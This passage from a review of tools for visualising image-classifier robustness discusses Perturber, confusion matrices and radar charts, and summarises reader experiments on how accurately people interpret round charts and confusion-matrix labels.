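Five machine-learning researchers tried Perturber. Three were surprised by how sensitive the adversarially trained network was to changes such as zooming and rotation, and two noticed that it was also sensitive to the background. One researcher had expected a network trained on pictures in different painting styles to be more vulnerable to blur than the ordinary network, but it wasn't, at least for the scene tested.

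Sietzen and colleagues then tested the first two observations on ResNet-50, a different network. On natural images with deliberately misleading backgrounds, the adversarially trained version labelled 12.3% correctly and the ordinary version 22.3%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. This fits the researchers' impression, but they give no baseline with ordinary backgrounds, so part of the gap may be because the adversarially trained version is less accurate in general.

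For rotation, they turned the camera around four 3D models and measured how much the network's raw scores changed:

$$f = \sum_v \frac{\lVert \mathbf{l}^* - \mathbf{l}^v \rVert_2}{s^*}.$$

Here $\mathbf{l}^*$ contains the scores of the ten highest-ranked classes in a reference view, $\mathbf{l}^v$ contains the scores of the same classes in view $v$, and $s^*$ is the standard deviation of all class scores in the reference view. The adversarially trained network had the higher value for three of the four models, which means that its scores were less stable, but not necessarily that it made more mistakes.

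Perturber trades coverage for speed. The user sees one scene at a time, so a striking failure could be typical or extremely rare. A confusion matrix for many photographs with the same change would show how common the failure is and which other classes it affects.

### Successes without a failure rate

These case studies show that people can find real patterns with the tools. The two follow-up tests of Perturber and the second set of digits for the Confusion Wheel are the best evidence, because they check a pattern on new data. The studies can't show how often users miss a pattern, since nobody knew in advance which failures existed. They also don't count how often users see a pattern where there is none. Sietzen and colleagues tested only selected observations, so two successes out of two are weak evidence about the rest.

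The choice of users matters too. Three of the five researchers who tried Perturber co-wrote its paper, and two of them had helped design it. Alsallakh and colleagues consulted one outside expert, who praised Blocks highly, but they acknowledge that its usability still needs a proper study. Görtler and colleagues surveyed practitioners before they built Neo, but demonstrated the finished program in scenarios of their own.

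A researcher could estimate both kinds of error by planting failures. In one set of saved predictions, they could change the predicted label of 20% of the noisy cats to "frog", then add other sets that differ only by chance. The share of planted failures that users found would give the rate of missed failures, and the number of patterns they reported in the other sets would give the rate of false alarms.

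### Searching for failing subgroups

Software could find some of the patterns that users overlook. Görtler and colleagues suggest that a program could search a large matrix for interesting parts, such as groups of classes with low accuracy, but they leave this to future work. Blocks already has a simple automatic search. The user chooses a number of blocks, and an algorithm divides the classes to make the blocks as dense as possible. The algorithm returns that number of blocks even if the errors are scattered at random, so the user still has to judge whether the blocks are meaningful.

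A failing subgroup may also be defined by properties that vary within classes. The food app's classifier might recognise curry in general but not small portions of it in dim light. If portion size and brightness are recorded for each photograph, a program can calculate accuracy for every combination. It should rank the subgroups by how much the transformation reduces their accuracy. Ranking them by accuracy on transformed images alone would also put groups that the classifier already got wrong on clean images near the top.

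With 20 yes-or-no properties, such a search covers 40 subgroups defined by one property and 760 defined by two. Testing all 800 at the 5% level could produce about 40 false alarms. The engineer could use half of her photographs for the search and the other half to test only the few worst subgroups. If the loss for small, dimly lit curries were 15 percentage points in the first half and nine in the second, nine would be the more reliable estimate, because she chose this subgroup for its unusually large loss in the first half.

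Even a careful search can only use properties that someone has recorded or a program can measure. If the classifier fails on patterned plates and the data has no information about plates, the failure will be spread over many subgroups and may not stand out in any of them. Looking through the misclassified photographs, as Advis and Blocks allow, might then be the quickest way to notice it.

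## What experiments with readers found

Controlled experiments can measure how often people misread a chart, which case studies of interactive tools cannot. Researchers show the same data in different charts, ask questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Several teams have tested round charts and confusion matrices this way. Their results mostly favour straight scales and plainly labelled matrices, but the data came from other fields, such as road traffic and criminal justice.

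### Directions and distances

Diehl, Beck and Burch (2010), in *Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, compared a square grid with a round one divided into rings and sectors like a dartboard. The square grid had as many rows as columns, and the round one had as many rings as sectors. Participants saw a grid with one or three green cells, then a blank screen, for one second each. The grid then reappeared elsewhere on the screen with one green cell missing, and they had four seconds to click that cell's position in the grid. The grids ranged from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 cells, and each of the 674 participants did eight trials online.

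Readers clicked the right cell 60% of the time on square grids and 55% of the time on round ones. Correct answers took 1,417 milliseconds on average on square grids and 1,661 on round ones. Both differences are statistically significant, but a quarter of a second makes little difference to an engineer who studies a chart for several minutes.

Participants did better with the round grid when they had only one green cell to remember, and with the square grid when they had three. On the round grid, they chose the right sector in 76% of trials but the right ring in only 62%. Diehl and colleagues therefore advise designers to put the more important dimension in the sectors. If the result carries over to radar charts, the food app's engineer would remember which axis had a dent better than she would remember its depth. That may be enough in a program like Advis, where she only needs to know which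 corner to click before moving on to the confusion matrix.

Part of the gap between sectors and rings may come from the shape of the cells. When there are as many sectors as rings, a cell halfway out is about three times as wide as it is deep, so a slightly misplaced click is more likely to land in the wrong ring than in the wrong sector. On square grids, participants got rows and columns right equally often. Diehl and colleagues noticed the gap only while exploring their data, and they call such observations preliminary.

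Positions about halfway between the centre and the edge were the hardest to remember. On an axis from 0% to 100%, many robustness scores lie in this region.

Participants did slightly better with round grids than with square ones in their last four trials, which suggested that readers might just need more practice with round grids. Diehl and colleagues tested this in a second study, in which 21 people, nearly all computer scientists, did 160 trials each. Accuracy improved over the first three of 20 rounds, but by about the same amount on both kinds of grid.

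The second study also added grey cells in random places as landmarks. These raised accuracy from 40% to 63% overall and helped more on square grids. Without them, readers were about equally accurate on the two grids. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the centre of a circle already serves as a landmark, so adding others helps less. Most published charts have plenty of landmarks, such as grid lines and labels, which should favour the straight layout.

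### Reading values from round charts

Waldner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Radial and Linear Charts for Visualizing Daily Patterns*, compared bar charts with rose charts, which are bar charts bent into a circle so that each bar becomes a wedge. They showed 92 non-experts, recruited online, the number of traffic accidents in Staten Island for each hour of the day. The data appeared as bar charts or rose charts, with either one chart covering 24 hours or two covering 12 hours each. The 12-hour rose charts were laid out like clock faces.

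In one task, participants looked at a chart for ten seconds and then wrote down everything they had noticed. In others, they had to click on the bar for a given hour or find the highest bar. Over all tasks, participants were fastest and most accurate with the plain 24-hour bar chart, and they liked it best. Waldner and colleagues had expected the clock faces to help people find and interpret times of day, because most people learn to read a clock as children. The value scale was 140 pixels long in all four versions, so a longer scale doesn't explain the bar chart's advantage.

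Hours of the day should suit a round chart unusually well, since 11 p.m. is next to midnight. Distortion types such as noise, blur and fog don't form a cycle, so a round chart has less benefit to make up for the loss of a straight scale. However, this experiment used rose charts, which have no line joining the values, so it can't show whether people recognise the outline of a radar chart.

Waldner and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study by Goldberg and Helfman, who found that people had more trouble reading values from round charts than from straight ones. Participants also found data points more efficiently with bars than with lines, whether the chart was round or straight. Both findings count against the radar chart, which is round and made of lines.

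In *Rose Charts* (2025), Kiesel, Riehmann and Froehlich measured how large the errors can be. They asked 100 people to estimate values between 5% and 95% from a bar chart and from a rose chart with six sectors, where the length of each wedge represented its value. Each person made 114 estimates, using charts of three sizes. On average, participants read a wedge of 50% as about 35%, and they underestimated values below 20% by 60% to 80% of the true value. With bars, average estimates ranged from 15% too high to 5% too low.

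Kiesel and colleagues explain this by the area of the wedge. A wedge that reaches halfway to the edge fills only a quarter of its sector, so someone who judged purely by area would answer 25%. People also tend to perceive differences in area as smaller than they are. A common formula for this raises the area to the power of 0.7:

$$\text{perceived value} = (r^2)^{0.7} = r^{1.4},$$

where $r$ is the length of the wedge as a share of the maximum. For a wedge of 50% this gives 38%. The actual average of about 35% lies between the two predictions. Above about 65%, participants seemed to switch to judging by length, perhaps by looking at the gap between the end of the wedge and the edge of the circle.

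A filled radar chart may cause the same error. A model with 50% accuracy on every axis fills a quarter of the chart's area, so a reader who judges by the coloured area may think the model is less accurate than it is. The error would probably be smaller on a chart with a labelled scale. Kiesel and colleagues showed participants examples of only 0% and 100%, so participants had to guess whether length or area represented the value. Every sector except the one they were asked about was also empty.

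Shrinking the charts from 54 to 27 millimetres across didn't significantly increase readers' errors, but shrinking them to 13.5 millimetres did. An analyst who compares 20 models with 20 tiny radar charts on one page should therefore expect readers to make larger errors. Kiesel and colleagues recommend using bar charts whenever possible, and adding grid lines when a rose chart is unavoidable.

### Radar charts and star glyphs

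Albo, Lanir and colleagues (2016) tested radar charts in *Off the Radar*, which has the same title as the critical article in Significance. They focused on composite indicators, which combine several measures into one, such as a country's score for its use of information technology. The mean corruption error is also a composite indicator.

One experiment showed participants the same data in a radar chart and two other round designs, the flower chart and the circle chart. The flower chart, used in the OECD's Better Life Index, gives each measure its own petal. The radar chart was the least effective and the least popular. Participants strongly preferred the flower chart, but whether it or the circle chart gave better results depended on the task.

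This experiment had no straight chart, so it can't show how much better bars would have done. But it suggests that the circle isn't the radar chart's only problem, since the other two designs were also round. Another possible cause is the line joining the values, which creates a shape that depends on the order of the axes, while a petal looks the same whatever its neighbours are.

Star glyphs are tiny radar charts, usually without labels, that designers show in large numbers. According to Waldner and colleagues, Fuchs and colleagues compared a star glyph and a coloured clock with two straight designs, a small line chart and a coloured stripe, again for daily data. People compared values most accurately and efficiently with the straight designs, but the round ones worked better for finding a particular time. This fits the experiment with the dartboard-like grid, where people remembered directions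 better than distances.

### Mixing up actual and predicted classes

People make quite different mistakes with confusion matrices. Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2018), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, observed 18 people thinking aloud as they answered questions about classifiers. Six worked in machine learning, six in other mathematical fields and six in neither. Two people from each group used a confusion matrix, two used a ROC curve, and two used Classee, a bar chart that the researchers had designed. A ROC curve plots the share of positive cases that a classifier finds against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags.

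Five of the six people with the matrix confused false positives with false negatives. Most tables can be read row by row, but a confusion matrix shows a class's errors in both its row and its column. Some participants, including both machine-learning practitioners who used the matrix, looked at only one of the two. The headings made this worse because both axes listed the same class names. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues suggest writing "Actual Class A" and "Classified as Class B" instead. One participant proposed showing an arrow from the actual class to the predicted one when the user points at a cell.

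The people who used ROC curves misread error rates. Some mistook a rate for a number of errors. Others divided by the wrong total, so they confused recall with precision. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a matrix of percentages if the designer doesn't say whether the rows or the columns add up to 100%.

Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019) list all 15 tasks in a longer paper about the same study. Some of the questions with several classes resemble those an analyst has to ask after a transformation. For example, participants had to decide whether the classifier was likely to overestimate the number of objects in class A. In a confusion matrix, a class is overestimated when its column total is larger than its row total, and an analyst would spot a bucket class the same way.

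Participants did well when they only had to find the class with the most errors of one kind. When they had to say what would happen on new data, most answers were wrong. People with the bar chart soon made few mistakes, but the others continued to make many. On the earlier two-class questions, non-experts who used a table of counts were also overconfident in their wrong answers.

The groups were very small, and Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues warn against generalising from the numbers. They also had an interest in the success of their own design. Still, the earlier example of cats, dogs and frogs shows why it might work. In this simplified sketch, each symbol stands for five images: "−" for images of the class that the classifier missed, "#" for correct answers and "+" for images of other classes that it assigned to this one.

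```
                     missed | correct and wrongly received
Noise      cat   −−−−−−−−−− | ##########++
           dog   −−−−−−−−−− | ##########++
           frog             | ####################++++++++++++++++
Rotation   cat   −−−−−−−−−− | ##########+++++++++
           dog   −−−−−−−−−− | ##########+++++++++
           frog             | ####################++
```

The long row of plus signs shows that frog is a bucket class under noise, so the reader doesn't have to add up a column. Under rotation, the sketch shows that cat and dog each received 45 images, but not that nearly all of them came from the other class. Classee splits each bar to show the two largest sources of errors and highlights the matching parts when the user selects a class. The matrix shows every source at once. Some of the machine-learning practitioners said they would use both.

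A separate controlled study compared the confusion matrix with Squares, a visualisation that also shows prediction scores. Practitioners assessed a classifier's performance faster and more accurately with Squares. The two differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show which features of Squares helped.

### Better labels for the matrix

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, using real results from COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In a preliminary survey of 102 people, 98% had difficulty with terms such as "false positive", and 54% found it hard to tell in which direction to read the table.

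For the main experiment, they assigned 483 people who had never heard of confusion matrices to one of five displays. The first was a standard matrix. The second had the same layout but replaced the technical terms with descriptions such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used these descriptions in a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart whose arrows led from one category to the next. Everyone answered 11 questions about two groups of defendants. The results below are average numbers of correct answers:

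| Display | Find a number (4 questions) | Compare groups or work out a percentage (4) | Predict a new case (3) | Total (11) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

People answered 74% of the questions correctly on average with the plain labels, up from 60% with the standard matrix. The 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.9 to 2.2 questions, so the labels clearly helped. People took 410 seconds with the labelled matrix and 489 with the standard one, but that difference could be due to chance.

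The labels helped most with finding a number. They made no significant difference to the second group of questions, two of which asked for percentages that are easy to confuse. One was the percentage of non-reoffenders whom the algorithm had labelled high risk, and the other was the percentage of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend. The first is a percentage of an actual class, like recall, and the second is a percentage of a predicted class, like precision. A designer can save readers the calculation by printing recall and precision at the edges of the matrix.

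The evidence for the flow chart is weaker. Readers gave 0.73 more correct answers with it than with the labelled matrix, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.4. But Shen and colleagues compared three new designs with the labelled matrix, and the flow chart's advantage would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The flow chart also didn't differ significantly from the bar chart. With ten classes, it would need up to 100 arrows, so it suits a few selected classes better than a whole matrix.

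Participants' opinions of a chart did not reliably show how much it helped them. The plain labels improved both their scores and their ratings of how easy the matrix was to understand; the ratings rose from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart improved their scores but not their ratings, possibly because it was unfamiliar. Designers therefore have reason to be cautious when a study reports only which chart people liked best.

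Labels such as "actual curry" and "predicted soup" are already plainer than "false negative", so the gain for a matrix of dishes would probably be smaller. The problem of direction remains, however. Participants in these studies had to keep track of only the actual and predicted classes, but readers of a difference matrix must also keep track of the sign, because an increase of 37 is an improvement on the diagonal and means more errors everywhere else. Colouring the cells by whether the change is an improvement, rather than by whether the count went up, might make this easier.

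### Choosing a chart for a task

Radar charts make most sense when the reader is looking for a direction or an overall shape rather than a number. The CDC's *Radar Charts*, guidance from the US public health agency, recommends them for showing profiles of strengths and weaknesses on a common scale. When the food app's engineer compares two models under rotation, cropping and noise, she can see from a single deep dent which distortion to investigate, without knowing the dent's exact depth. The results for the dartboard-like grid and the star glyphs give some indirect support for this use.

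A radar chart can also show that one model is better on every distortion, because that model's outline then encloses the other's. But none of the experiments above tested this task, and a table or paired bars would show the same thing.

The case for straight charts is strongest when models have different weaknesses. For example, SEG-MIL-CBM does better than Label-Free CBM under Gaussian noise but worse under brightness changes. To decide between them, an engineer has to compare the two gaps. Diehl and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged positions along a common scale more accurately than lengths, angles or slopes. A dot plot shows both gaps along one scale, whereas a radar chart shows them in different directions, so the reader has to rotate one mentally.

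| Task in a robustness test | Suitable display | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the one distortion that hurts a model most | Radar chart with few axes, or sorted bars | Indirect: people remembered sectors better than rings |
| See that one model is better everywhere | Radar chart with two outlines, or paired bars | Not tested in these experiments |
| Read a model's accuracy under noise | Bars or dots with a labelled scale | Strong: Kiesel and colleagues, Waldner and colleagues |
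| Weigh a gain under noise against a loss under brightness changes | Dot plot of the differences | Indirect: people compared values better on straight scales |
| Find a bucket class | Bars of missed and received images, or a matrix with column totals | Weak: Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues had six users per display |
| Find out what the wrong answers are | Confusion matrix with "actual" and "predicted" in the labels | Good for two classes: Shen and colleagues |

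Even for the first two tasks, the evidence shows only that a radar chart may be good enough, not that people do better with one than with sorted or paired bars. An analyst who expects follow-up questions about amounts might as well start with a bar chart.

### How far the results transfer

Most of the participants were members of the public. Waldner, Shen and Kiesel and their colleagues recruited theirs on crowdsourcing sites, and the 674 people in the first study by Diehl and colleagues were German-speaking internet users. Developers who look at confusion matrices every week have more practice, but this may not change which chart is better, since the computer scientists in the second study by Diehl and colleagues improved equally on both grids. The machine-learning practitioners still overlooked half of the errors in a matrix, so practice does not prevent all mistakes.

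The data in these experiments is less representative of robustness analysis than the participants are. The experiments on round charts used traffic accidents, composite indicators and coloured cells, and Shen and colleagues used a classifier with only two classes. None of the participants had to compare a classifier's results before and after a transformation, search a large matrix for a faint vertical line, or judge whether a dent in an outline was larger than its margin of error. The basic findings about length, area and labels probably apply to robustness charts too, because they concern how people see and read rather than where the numbers come from. It is much less certain that people would notice a bucket class among 1,000 columns.

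The 2025 study by Kiesel and colleagues measured readers' error on single values more precisely than the older work did. But its participants estimated one wedge at a time and never compared two models or two distortions, so this gap remains.

An experiment on the missing case would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could use the confusion matrices that Jung and colleagues stored for CIFAR-10-C as realistic data with known answers. They could show developers the same two models as either a radar chart or a dot plot and ask which model loses less accuracy under blur, or which is better for an app with a given mix of distortions. If each person answered one question, and 70% were correct with one chart and 80% with the other, researchers would need about 290 people per chart for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number, which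 would help because developers are harder to recruit than crowdworkers.
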